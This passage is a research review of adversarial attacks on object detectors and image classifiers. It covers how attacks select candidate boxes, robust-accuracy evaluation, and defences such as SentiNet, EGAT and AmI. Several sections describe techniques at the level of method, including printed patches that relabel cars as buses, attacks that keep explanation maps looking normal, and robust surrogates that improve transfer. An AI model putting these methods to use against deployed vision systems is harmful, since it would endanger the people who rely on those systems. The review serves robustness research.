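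The candidates also change during the attack. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) points out that the most confident box can keep changing, so an attacker who always targets the top box may keep switching between candidates. In a two-stage detector, the perturbation can also produce new region proposals, which the second stage may still classify correctly. Detectors that don't use non-maximum suppression, such as YOLO26, should have fewer duplicates, although another candidate might still replace the one under attack.

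### How earlier attacks chose their candidates

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, dealt with the duplicates by attacking as many candidates as possible. In their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the attacker gives each candidate n a wrong class l′ to replace its correct class l, and minimises

$$\sum_n \left[f_{l_n}(x, n) - f_{l'_n}(x, n)\right]$$

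where f is a class score before the softmax. Every candidate has the same weight. To cover proposals that might appear only after the perturbation, Xie and colleagues made the first stage of Faster R-CNN discard a proposal only if its IoU with a better one exceeded 0.9, instead of the usual 0.7. This raised the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per picture. They then kept those that had an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and a confidence above 0.1 in its class. A box that barely touches the object can therefore count as much as one that fits it perfectly.

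DAG reduced the mAP of one version of Faster R-CNN from 69.1 to 5.9, and adding proposals made the attack stronger. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation, mAP was 68.7, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern, not its size.

These results don't show that DAG can produce a chosen label, because Xie and colleagues drew the wrong classes at random and measured only mAP. DAG also drops a candidate from the sum as soon as its label is wrong, even if it isn't the label the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants a car to be labelled a bus, DAG stops targeting a candidate once it is labelled a truck. Equal weights are also a problem when a picture contains several objects, because an object with 300 candidates counts ten times as much as one with 30. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) criticises earlier attacks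 for concentrating on objects with many proposals and missing the others.

TOG, the attack by Chow and colleagues, uses the detector's training loss to choose which candidates to change. The attacker takes the list of objects in the picture, changes the car's label to "bus", keeps its box, and runs PGD to reduce the loss on the edited list. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024), which uses TOG, notes that the list can come from the detector's own predictions, so the attacker doesn't need a labelled picture. Chow and colleagues describe a training loss that assigns each object to one candidate according to the position of the object's centre. That assignment doesn't depend on how many other candidates currently fit the car, or on how hard they would be to change.

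TOG reduced the average precision of nearly every class to almost zero on a small version of YOLOv3, whether the chosen label was the detector's most likely wrong answer or its least likely one. Like DAG's results, these figures don't show how often the detector gave objects the chosen label.

Shapira and colleagues choose candidates by position. They designed a printed patch for a car's bonnet that makes YOLO classify the car as a bus. During training, they record the car's box in the clean frame, then collect every candidate in the attacked frame that has an IoU of at least 0.45 with it, whatever its current label. Non-maximum suppression usually uses the same threshold, so it would normally merge these candidates with the car. They train the patch to raise the bus score of all these candidates and lower the car score of those still labelled "car". Raising the bus score gets four times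 the weight, because a candidate that loses its car score too early can fall below the detector's confidence threshold and drop out of the training.

They tested this choice by training a second patch only on candidates that the detector currently labelled as cars.

| Patch, tested on YOLOv5s | Cars switched to "bus" | Double detections |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Trained on candidates still labelled "car" | 55.3% | 42.6% |
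| Trained on all overlapping candidates | 94.6% | 12.2% |

This is strong evidence that the choice of candidates matters, since the two trained patches differ only in that choice. The 94.6% slightly overstates the result, though. It and the percentage of double detections add up to more than 100%, so some cars must be counted in both columns. If both percentages refer to the same cars, between 82.4% and 87.8% of them appeared only as buses.

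The patch also worked on two toy cars, switching the label in 95.9% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a random patch. It transferred poorly to other detectors. On YOLOv4, it switched the label on 10.4% of the cars and caused double detections on 43.0%, while a random patch caused no double detections. A patch made for one detector may therefore switch the labels of some of another detector's candidates and leave the rest unchanged.

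Shapira and colleagues average over the selected candidates, so each has the same weight within its part of the loss. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* had already proposed a patch attack that gives more weight to boxes closer to the object, because they are more likely to be correct predictions. But closeness doesn't measure how hard a candidate is to change.

### Quality and attack cost

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Specific Importance-Awareness Matters*, combine these considerations in a targeted attack on the raw predictions, before non-maximum suppression. They criticise earlier attacks for using task-independent measures of importance and for weighting candidates in an all-or-nothing way. For example, a candidate's confidence is the same whether the attacker wants it labelled a bus or a boat, but one label may be much harder to produce than the other.

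Their method first gives each candidate a task-specific importance score, then uses the scores to select which candidates to attack, and finally optimises the selected candidates together with soft weights, so that some count more than others. The paper's abstract describes the score as taking into account "both the qualities and the attack costs of predictions". It gives no formula and doesn't specify whether a high cost raises or lowers a candidate's importance.

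The quality of a candidate could mean its confidence, how well its box fits the object, or both. Confidence matters to the attacker because a confident candidate is likely to appear in the output. Fit matters because if the detector outputs a badly fitting candidate as the bus, the box will move too far for the attack to succeed.

One way to estimate how much an attack must change the pixels is to adapt the formula that Etmann and colleagues used for classifiers, which divides the gap between two class scores by the size of the gradient of that gap. A candidate with a gap of 4 and a gradient of size 2 would need a change of size 2, while one with a gap of 3 and a gradient of size 1 would need a change of size 3. The candidate with the larger gap needs the smaller change because its scores respond more strongly to the pixels. *Targeted context attack for object detection*, by a different group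 (Sun, Zhang and colleagues), provides evidence that the size of the required change matters in practice. It reports that existing targeted attacks do especially badly when the correct label and the chosen one are far apart.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested their method on eleven detectors with DIOR and DOTA, two standard collections of aerial and satellite images. Their public code page gives an example run with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 16, presumably out of 255. It also links to the test sets from *Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Pei and Sun, 2024), which contain 2,000 images from each collection.

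They also extended the attack in three directions:

- random target classes
- oriented detection, where boxes rotate to follow objects such as ships that can lie at any angle
- targeted patches, which change a limited area instead of the whole picture

In the abstract, Sun and colleagues call the method's effectiveness substantial and report that it generalises better to these settings, but they give no success rates. The abstract therefore supports the claim that the method works on a wide range of detectors, but readers cannot use it to estimate how much the importance score improves on equal weighting, or how much of the gain comes from selection rather than soft weights.

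### An illustration with four candidates

The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker wants a detector to report a plane as a ship. Four candidates overlap the plane, and the detector ignores any with a quality of 0.5 or less. A candidate's gap is the number of points by which the attacker must raise its ship score relative to its plane score. Each candidate also has a score invented for this example, which is its quality divided by its gap. The perturbation budget allows 10 points in total, which the attacker divides among the candidates in proportion to their weights.

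| Candidate | Quality | Cost | Quality ÷ cost | Points with equal weights | Points with soft weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.5, still a plane | 3, becomes a ship |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.5, becomes a ship | 4, becomes a ship |
| C | 0.4 | 4 | 0.1 | 2.5, still a plane | 1, still a plane |
| D | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5, becomes a ship | 2, becomes a ship |

With equal weights, the attacker uses half the budget on C and D, which never appear in the output. The detector still classifies A as a plane but classifies B as a ship, so it outputs both. With soft weights, the detector classifies both A and B as ships, non-maximum suppression keeps only A, and the output is a single ship where the plane is.

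Selecting only A and B and giving each 5 points would work equally well. Soft weights are more useful when the attacker can't clearly separate the candidates that matter from those that don't.

Dividing by the number of points a candidate needs isn't always the best choice. If the detector reported everything above 0.25, C would appear as a plane, and the soft weights would lead to a double detection. Weights proportional to the points needed would turn all four candidates into ships, because together they need exactly 10 points. With a budget of only 5 points, those weights would turn none of them, while the soft weights would still turn B and D, producing a double detection, which counts as a success under Chow and colleagues' definition. An attacker with a tight budget should therefore favour candidates that need few points, while an attacker with enough points to change every candidate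 should spend more on those that need more.

Real candidates are less independent than this. Neighbouring boxes share most of their features, so raising the "ship" score of one usually raises it for the others too, and the effort needed for each doesn't simply add up.

The same weighting problem arises when an attacker optimises against several detectors at once. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) reports that in targeted attacks the loss of YOLOv3 can be nearly 60 times as large as that of Faster R-CNN. With equal weights, the attack would mostly optimise against YOLOv3, so the method balances the weights of the surrogate models.

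### Ranking outputs and ranking pixels

Task-specific importance ranks the detector's outputs. The score can show that candidate A matters more than candidate C, but not which pixels to change to turn A into a ship. An attribution map ranks parts of the input by how much they affect a given output, so the attacker has to choose that output first.

An attacker could combine them by using the importance scores as weights in a joint map:

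$$m = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\partial\left(f^i_t - f^i_c\right)}{\partial x}$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance of candidate i, and $f^i_t$ and $f^i_c$ are its scores for the chosen class and the current one. A pixel gets a large value if changing it moves the important candidates towards the chosen class. Like other gradient maps, this map would probably help more with placing a small patch or choosing a few pixels than with a white-box attack under an L∞ budget.

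The scores could also replace RAD's starting values, which are close to zero for the most confident outputs. The relevance map would then focus on the candidates that a targeted attack most needs to change. It is not known whether this would improve the attack.

### Filtering outputs by confidence

A simpler way to rank outputs is to discard the weak ones. Cilloni, Walter and Fleming (2022), in *Focused Adversarial Attacks*, do this in an untargeted attack that tries to make a detector report nothing. They note that RetinaNet, a single-stage detector, produces about 8 million class scores for one picture. In an example image, 99.98% of these were 0.05 or lower. The attacker adds up only the scores above a threshold θ,

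$$\mathrm{FA}(x) = \sum_{\hat y_{ij} > \theta} \hat y_{ij}$$

where $\hat y_{ij}$ is the score of class j at location i, and changes the picture to reduce the sum.

On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, five steps of this attack cut Faster R-CNN from 77.8 to 5.6 mAP, compared with 38.8 for PGD and 5.0 for DAG. The attack cut SSD300 from 68.6 to 4.8, compared with 53.1 for PGD. The paper also lists 64.0 for DAG on SSD300, but DAG needs region proposals, which SSD300 doesn't have. This figure probably comes from a transferred perturbation and so isn't a fair comparison.

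Filtering does seem to help the attack. When Cilloni and colleagues varied the threshold in a test on 500 COCO pictures, the five-step attack worked best at about 0.5 and less well at higher or lower values. This test is more informative than the gap between the focused attack and PGD, which doesn't isolate the filter's effect because PGD normally uses the training loss instead of a sum of class scores. Filtering saves little time, however. Five steps took 677 milliseconds with a threshold of 0.5, compared with 705 for PGD, probably because the attacker still has to run the whole network forwards and backwards.

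The filter wouldn't work unchanged in a targeted attack. The "bus" score of a car candidate usually starts near zero, so the filter would discard the score the attacker wants to raise. An attacker would have to select whole candidates and then change both class scores, as Shapira and colleagues do.

### Copying the features of a target object

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, avoid choosing among an existing object's candidates by inventing a new object. Their attack, TFA, uses a guide picture that contains the target object, such as a cat. The attacker perturbs another picture until its internal features resemble the cat's. To copy the cat and not its background, they weight each feature of the guide picture:

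$$w_i = \max(0, \alpha_i)\cdot\max(0, v_i^{g})$$

Here $v_i^{g}$ is feature map i of the guide picture and $\alpha_i$ is the average gradient of the cat score over that map, as in Grad-CAM. The gradient $\alpha_i$ is large for feature maps that support "cat", and $v_i^{g}$ is large where those maps respond strongly. The attacker then minimises the weighted squared difference between the two pictures' features. TFA therefore uses an attribution map, but one that explains the guide picture rather than the picture under attack.

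The weights made a clear difference on Faster R-CNN. Zhang and colleagues tried to add eight kinds of object to 1,000 COCO images, using 80 steps and an L∞ limit of 16 levels. They ran the same test on YOLOv5 with a limit of 8.

| Weights | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 90.9% |
| Feature maps only | 32.0% | 94.8% |
| Locations only | 29.0% | 94.0% |
| Both | 42.1% | 96.1% |

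The comparison is well controlled because the attack and the guide pictures stay the same and only the weights change. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, so the weights can't help merely by making the steps larger. Nearly half of the improvement on Faster R-CNN comes from two of the eight classes, motorcycles and teddy bears. Each class has only one guide picture, so the size of the gain may depend a good deal on which pictures Zhang and colleagues picked. They didn't test the simpler option of copying all the features inside the target object's box.

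TFA did much better than TOG, which Zhang and colleagues had to adapt because it normally relabels existing objects. The adapted TOG succeeded on 17.2% of attempts against Faster R-CNN and 0.2% against YOLOv5, while TFA reached 99.8% on YOLOv5 with the same perturbation limit of 16. A rate this low may reflect a poor adaptation of TOG more than a weakness of attacking outputs. Zhang and colleagues suspect raising the class score and the objectness score pulled the perturbation in different directions.

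Because TFA doesn't depend on the objects already in a picture, one perturbation can work on many pictures. A single perturbation per class made Faster R-CNN detect the target object in 42.6% of unseen COCO pictures, about the same as perturbations made for individual pictures. But the attack on Faster R-CNN needs a high limit on perturbation size. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the limit from 16 levels to 8, the success rate of the individual perturbations fell from 42.1% to 8.0%.

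## How do the aims of attack studies differ from those of robustness studies?

A researcher can show that a model has a weakness by finding one perturbation within the budget that fools it, but showing that the model is robust requires ruling out every such perturbation, including ones that no existing attack would find. An attack that suits an attacker because it is hard to see or needs few queries may therefore be a poor measure of robustness.

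### Robust accuracy as a worst case

For n test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, robust accuracy is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta \in S}\;\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right]$$

where f is the model's output and the bracket is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts only if the model gets it right under every perturbation in the budget S. An attack tries only some of them, so accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

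A second attack can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy even if it is weaker than the first. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on 60 of 100 images and attack B fools it on 50. Attack A alone shows that robust accuracy is at most 40%. If B succeeds on 15 of the 40 images where A failed, both attacks fail on only 25, and the bound falls to 25%.

The two versions of Sparse-RS show how much the choice of attack matters. On images with a single detection, the unguided attack left 23.1% of YOLO's detections intact, while the guided version, confined to a sufficient pixel set, left 35.9%. An evaluator who ran only the guided attack would overstate the detector's robustness by at least 12.8 percentage points. The unguided attack can make any change that the guided one can, so 23.1% is the better upper bound on robustness, though the true worst case could be much lower.

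The guided attack might give the better bound when the budget limits how visible a change can be instead of how many pixels it affects. Navaratnarajah and colleagues report that when they allowed only a small visible difference, the guided versions of the attacks succeeded more often than the unguided ones. An evaluator using this kind of budget should therefore run both versions.

Attacks can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, so establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. Suppose a classifier's top score leads the runner-up by 2 points, and the network's design guarantees that this lead changes by at most 4 points per unit of L2 change to the picture. Then no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the label. The share of test images that the model labels correctly and that have such a guarantee is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For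 detectors, *LipSSD* (2026) describes certified defences as still at an early stage.

### What each side optimises and reports

The usual objective of adversarial training contains both sides' problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

An attacker works on the inner part, with the weights θ fixed, while a defender works on the outer part, looking for weights that keep the loss low even under the attacker's best attack.

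| | Attack studies | Robustness studies |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher changes | the perturbation | the model, or a filter that rejects suspicious inputs |
| Main result | success rate | accuracy on clean images and under the strongest attack |
| Other results | visibility, queries, transfer | resistance to adaptive attacks, false alarms, certified bounds |

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Adaptive attacks matter because a defence can stop existing attacks without making the model more robust, by breaking an assumption they rely on, such as the availability of useful gradients. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports that many early defences hid the gradients and that adaptive attacks later defeated them.

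Attack success rate and robust accuracy can also rank models differently. Attackers often test only images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, while robust accuracy counts every error. If a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and an attack succeeds on 60% of those, its robust accuracy is 36%. If a second model classifies only 60% of clean images correctly and the attack succeeds on 45% of those, its robust accuracy is 33%, even though the attack has a lower success rate against it.

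Success rates from different attack papers are hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues point out that researchers test different detectors on different subsets of the data and allow different numbers of queries. Many don't release their code, so it is difficult to rerun the attacks under equal conditions.

Some researchers who work on defenses explicitly distinguish attack studies from robustness studies. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify two studies as primarily attack-oriented, with no aim of improving robustness: the guided attack on 3D tracking by Cheng and colleagues and the targeted attack with task-specific importance by Sun and colleagues.

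### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A defender who chooses a weak attack, even by accident, will overstate the model's robustness. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, reduces this risk for image classifiers by fixing four attacks in advance. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores, so it can succeed where a defence has merely made the gradients useless. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

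RobustBench, a public leaderboard from the same year, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed perturbation budgets, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Its rules exclude some kinds of defence, including those that add randomness, because a fixed set of attacks can badly overestimate their robustness. If an adaptive attack reduces a classifier's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard can list the lower figure. The listed figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, but they are much easier to compare than figures from attacks chosen and tuned by each defender.

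Not all recent work follows this standard. In 2025, Awad and colleagues tested their adversarially trained classifiers with PGD and MIG, the attack that follows Integrated Gradients. The 2026 paper on explanation-guided training used the fast gradient sign method, its momentum version, PGD and SCA, which uses an image generator to make more natural-looking changes. These attacks are reasonable, but their results aren't directly comparable with RobustBench's.

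Neither AutoAttack nor RobustBench covers object detectors, which would need separate bounds for hidden objects, wrong labels and invented objects. Nguyen and colleagues call for standard evaluation protocols.

### SentiNet: using Grad-CAM to find a patch

Defenders also use attribution maps. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses Grad-CAM to find malicious patches that work on many pictures. Such a patch has to dominate the classifier's decision wherever it appears, so it should be bright on the map.

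The defence computes the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps every location above 15% of the map's maximum. This region may include part of a real object. To remove that part, the defence classifies separate segments of the picture, picks the two other classes with the highest confidence, and subtracts their Grad-CAM regions from the original region. It then pastes what remains onto clean test pictures and counts how often the classifier switches to the suspicious label.

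A large harmless object could also change many labels by covering what was there. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with noise in place of the region's contents. If the original region changes most labels but the classifier's confidence stays high with the noise, the region is probably malicious. If the noise also lowers the classifier's confidence, the region may just be hiding the objects underneath. A simple classifier trained on results from clean pictures makes the final decision.

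SentiNet caught 96.22% of attacks on average and accepted 95.36% of clean pictures. That acceptance rate might be too low for a service where attacks are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 pictures contained a patch, SentiNet would catch nearly all of them but would also flag about 460 clean pictures, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

Chou and colleagues also attacked SentiNet's own components in seven ways. They found that a patch faint enough on the map to avoid detection would usually fail on random pictures. This is good evidence for the defence because the attacker's two goals, avoiding detection and working across pictures, conflict. The argument doesn't extend to a perturbation that covers the whole picture or a patch made for one picture, since neither needs a small region that works across pictures.

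### Training a model with explanations

EGAT, the method in the 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues, uses maps during training instead of to filter inputs. Its loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{guide}} + L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first part is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises any change in the model's output or its Grad-CAM map when the defender perturbs each training image with PGD. The third penalises differences between the Grad-CAM map and a guide map that marks where the model should look. The last trains the model on blends of two images from the same class and encourages sparse maps.

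The guide map is a greyscale copy of the image, so it needs no human annotation, but it is crude. In a picture of a black dog on a pale floor, it would direct the model to the floor. Human-made guides worked better. In one test, they raised accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset from 39.0% to 45.4%.

Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on eight datasets and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at a budget of about 5/255. They also removed parts of the loss to test their effects. The table averages their results on seven of the datasets, leaving out Caltech101, where EGAT's accuracy under attack was far higher than on the other datasets.

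| Training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.5% |
| EGAT without the adversarial part | 17.4% |
| EGAT without the guide | 52.5% |
| Full EGAT | 50.5% |

Most of the robustness comes from the adversarial part. Removing the guide raised accuracy under attack on five of the eight datasets, left it unchanged on one and lowered it by less than a point on two. But the adversarial part also includes the penalty on changes to the Grad-CAM map, and the experiment doesn't isolate that penalty's effect. Training without the Grad-CAM penalty, but with the penalty on changes to the output, would show whether explanations make the model more robust.

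EGAT's headline gain of 37% in accuracy under attack is weak evidence that explanations help. Chen and colleagues compared EGAT with six published methods, but not with standard PGD training. The closest substitute for that comparison is EGAT without the explanation guide, which did slightly better than the full method. On clean images, EGAT averaged 83.7% accuracy across the seven datasets, compared with 82.9% for ordinary training.

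The guide's effect on the maps was also mixed. Chen and colleagues measured how far the model's confidence fell when they removed the highlighted region. A larger fall means that the map marked evidence the model used. Adding the guide improved this score on four datasets and worsened it on the other four.

On Caltech101, EGAT was 98.2% accurate under PGD and 99.7% on clean images. The gap is small enough that the result is worth checking with Square Attack, in case the training has made the gradients less useful to PGD. On pictures from wildlife cameras, accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% with a larger budget.

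### How a defence based on explanations failed

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, proposed AmI, a filter for face recognition. They reasoned that a network recognises a normal face by features such as the eyes and nose, while an adversarial perturbation works through neurons with no clear meaning to people. If so, strengthening the neurons for facial features should change the network's answer only on perturbed pictures.

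To find the neurons for a nose, Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses into a face and noted which neurons changed a lot. They then pasted the original nose into other faces and noted which neurons stayed nearly the same. They counted the neurons that passed both tests as nose neurons. Their detector, AmI, runs the original network alongside a copy in which the neurons for facial features respond more strongly and the others more weakly. If the two networks identify different people in a picture, AmI rejects it. They reported that AmI caught 94% of perturbed pictures from seven kinds of attack and rejected 9.91% of normal ones.

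Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, answered the title's question with a one-word abstract, "No." Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, built a perturbation that made the original network very confident in it, and checked whether the altered copy agreed. If it didn't, Carlini tried again. This always succeeded eventually, with a median of 25 attempts and an L∞ budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. AmI detected 0% of the final images.

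The figures of 94% and 0% are largely compatible, because a filter can stop most single attempts and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that AmI stopped about 97% of them. Robust accuracy measures the worst case, so the 0% figure matters more here. AmI would work much better against an attacker who could submit only one picture, but Tao and colleagues did not specify such a limit, and Carlini criticises their paper for not stating what kind of attacker AmI should resist.

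Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) disputed Carlini's test in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They objected that Carlini counted only the pictures that got past AmI, and showed that AmI could catch those pictures after they changed one setting, β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. With β at its default of 60, AmI caught only 19% of pictures from one patch attack, compared with the 97% that Tao and colleagues had reported. Ma and colleagues could reproduce the published figures only by choosing a different β for different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack in advance can't do.

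The change also produced many false alarms. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, found that with β at 5, AmI caught all 1,320 successful attacks but also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 pictures that the original network still classified correctly. Attacks had failed on these pictures, so the rate for untouched photographs could be different. Still, a filter that rejects so many correctly classified pictures is of little use. Neither follow-up tested an attack designed against the new setting, so neither shows that AmI is robust with β at 5.

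### Attacks that also control the map

A person might hope to spot an attack by looking at the attribution map, since an ordinary perturbation often makes it look strange. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), showed that an attacker can prevent this by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\min_{\delta \in S}\; L_{\text{label}}(x+\delta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{map}}(x+\delta)$$

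The first term moves the prediction towards the attacker's chosen label. The second keeps the explanation map close to a map the attacker chose, such as that of the clean picture. With full access to the classifier and the explanation method, the attack reached the chosen label more than 95% of the time, and its maps stayed much closer to the clean ones than ordinary PGD's maps did.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this works because a map describes only part of the classifier's behaviour. A coarse Grad-CAM map has far fewer values than the picture, so many different pictures can have almost the same map, and some of them may get different labels. An attacked picture can therefore have a normal-looking map, so a reviewer shouldn't take such a map as evidence that the prediction is right.

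Attacks can still succeed when the gradients are hidden. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) fooled both the classifiers and their explanation maps by combining a surrogate model with queries to the target. Checking several kinds of map may help more, because Zhang and colleagues found that images made to fool one explanation method often didn't fool another. But an attacker who knew which methods the defender used could add a term for each to the attack's objective, so this defence also needs to be tested against adaptive attacks.

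### Do attack papers help defenders?

Researchers often justify a new attack by saying that it will help others build more robust models. There is a good case for this, because testing with a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Carlini's one-page paper gave anyone considering the AmI defence a strong reason not to rely on it, though the paper didn't propose a better one.

Attacks on detectors have been useful in the same way. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested defences designed for small patches against patterns that covered a person's clothes. Average precision fell below 5.32% for every detector except the adversarially trained one, while random patterns did little harm. A developer who tested only against small patches could have concluded that several of these defences worked.

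Attackers also produce test data. The RAD paper released the AOCO images, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used 13 patch attacks to make 94,000 images for comparing 11 defences. It found that how accurately a defence located the patch was a poor guide to how well it protected the object, and that the object's average precision was a better one. It also found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences, which a fixed set of images can't reveal.

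The most direct benefit comes when researchers train a model on their own attack. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, found that attacking YOLOv4's objectness score did more damage than attacking its classes or box positions. They then perturbed each training picture in three ways, one for each kind of output, and trained the detector on the clean picture and whichever perturbed version raised the total loss most. This improved mAP under objectness attacks by up to 21 points on KITTI and 12 on a set of traffic pictures from COCO. Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, report substantial gains under PGD on DIOR, one of the aerial collections that Sun and colleagues used for their targeted attack.

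According to LipSSD, adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a specific attack goal, budget and loss, so its benefits may not carry over to other attacks or designs. In *PBCAT* (2025), however, patch-based training also improved robustness to clothing patterns that the detector hadn't seen in training.

Critics can reply that many attack papers stop before using their attacks to improve a model. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest using their sufficient pixel sets to focus adversarial training, but leave the experiment to future work. The benefit is uncertain because adversarial training exposes the model to the most damaging perturbations within the budget, and in their experiments, restricting attacks to these sets usually made the attacks less successful. The sets might still help if they reveal weaknesses that ordinary training misses, such as a reliance on the background,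 but testing this would require retraining a detector.

The other common criticism is that the attackers in these papers are unrealistic. Navaratnarajah and colleagues object to guided attacks that need a model's gradients or internal features. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) argues instead that nobody can attack individual pixels in the physical world. Someone who wants to hide from a street camera can wear a printed shirt, but can't adjust each pixel of the recorded image by a few levels.

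These objections are strong when a paper presents its attack as a practical danger, and much weaker when it aims to measure robust accuracy. Robust accuracy doesn't depend on what an attacker knows, so gradients are just a way to find a tighter bound. Some attackers do have the access these attacks need, since the weights of many YOLO models are public and anyone who uploads a picture to an online service controls its pixels. Attack papers would be more useful to defenders if they separated the two claims, testing practical danger with realistic access and robust accuracy with the strongest available attack.

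### Robust models as surrogates

Defence research can also help attackers. Awad and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers of 36 designs, then compared four of them with ordinarily trained versions of the same designs, using both as surrogates. They made perturbations with MIG at a budget of 16/255 and tested them on eight larger designs, in both ordinary and adversarially trained versions. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

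| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target, by 35 points against adversarially trained targets and 6 points against ordinary ones. A company that publishes the weights of an adversarially trained model may therefore mostly help attackers against other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues recommend testing both how well a model resists attacks and how well it works as a surrogate.

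Their explanation is that adversarial training makes models rely on the same recognisable parts of an object. Integrated Gradients maps of an ostrich highlighted its head, body and legs for an adversarially trained network, and feathers and background for an ordinary one. This is consistent with the sparser, more image-like maps other researchers have found, but a few maps aren't enough to show that shared features cause the transfer.

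The large budget also makes the result less surprising. Awad and colleagues trained the models to resist changes of 2/255 but attacked them with changes eight times as large, at 16/255. PGD with direct access to the models had already reduced most of them to below 13% accuracy at 5/255, so they had little robustness left at 16/255. Repeating the transfer test at 2/255 would show whether an attacker can use one robust model to defeat another within the limits that both were trained to withstand.
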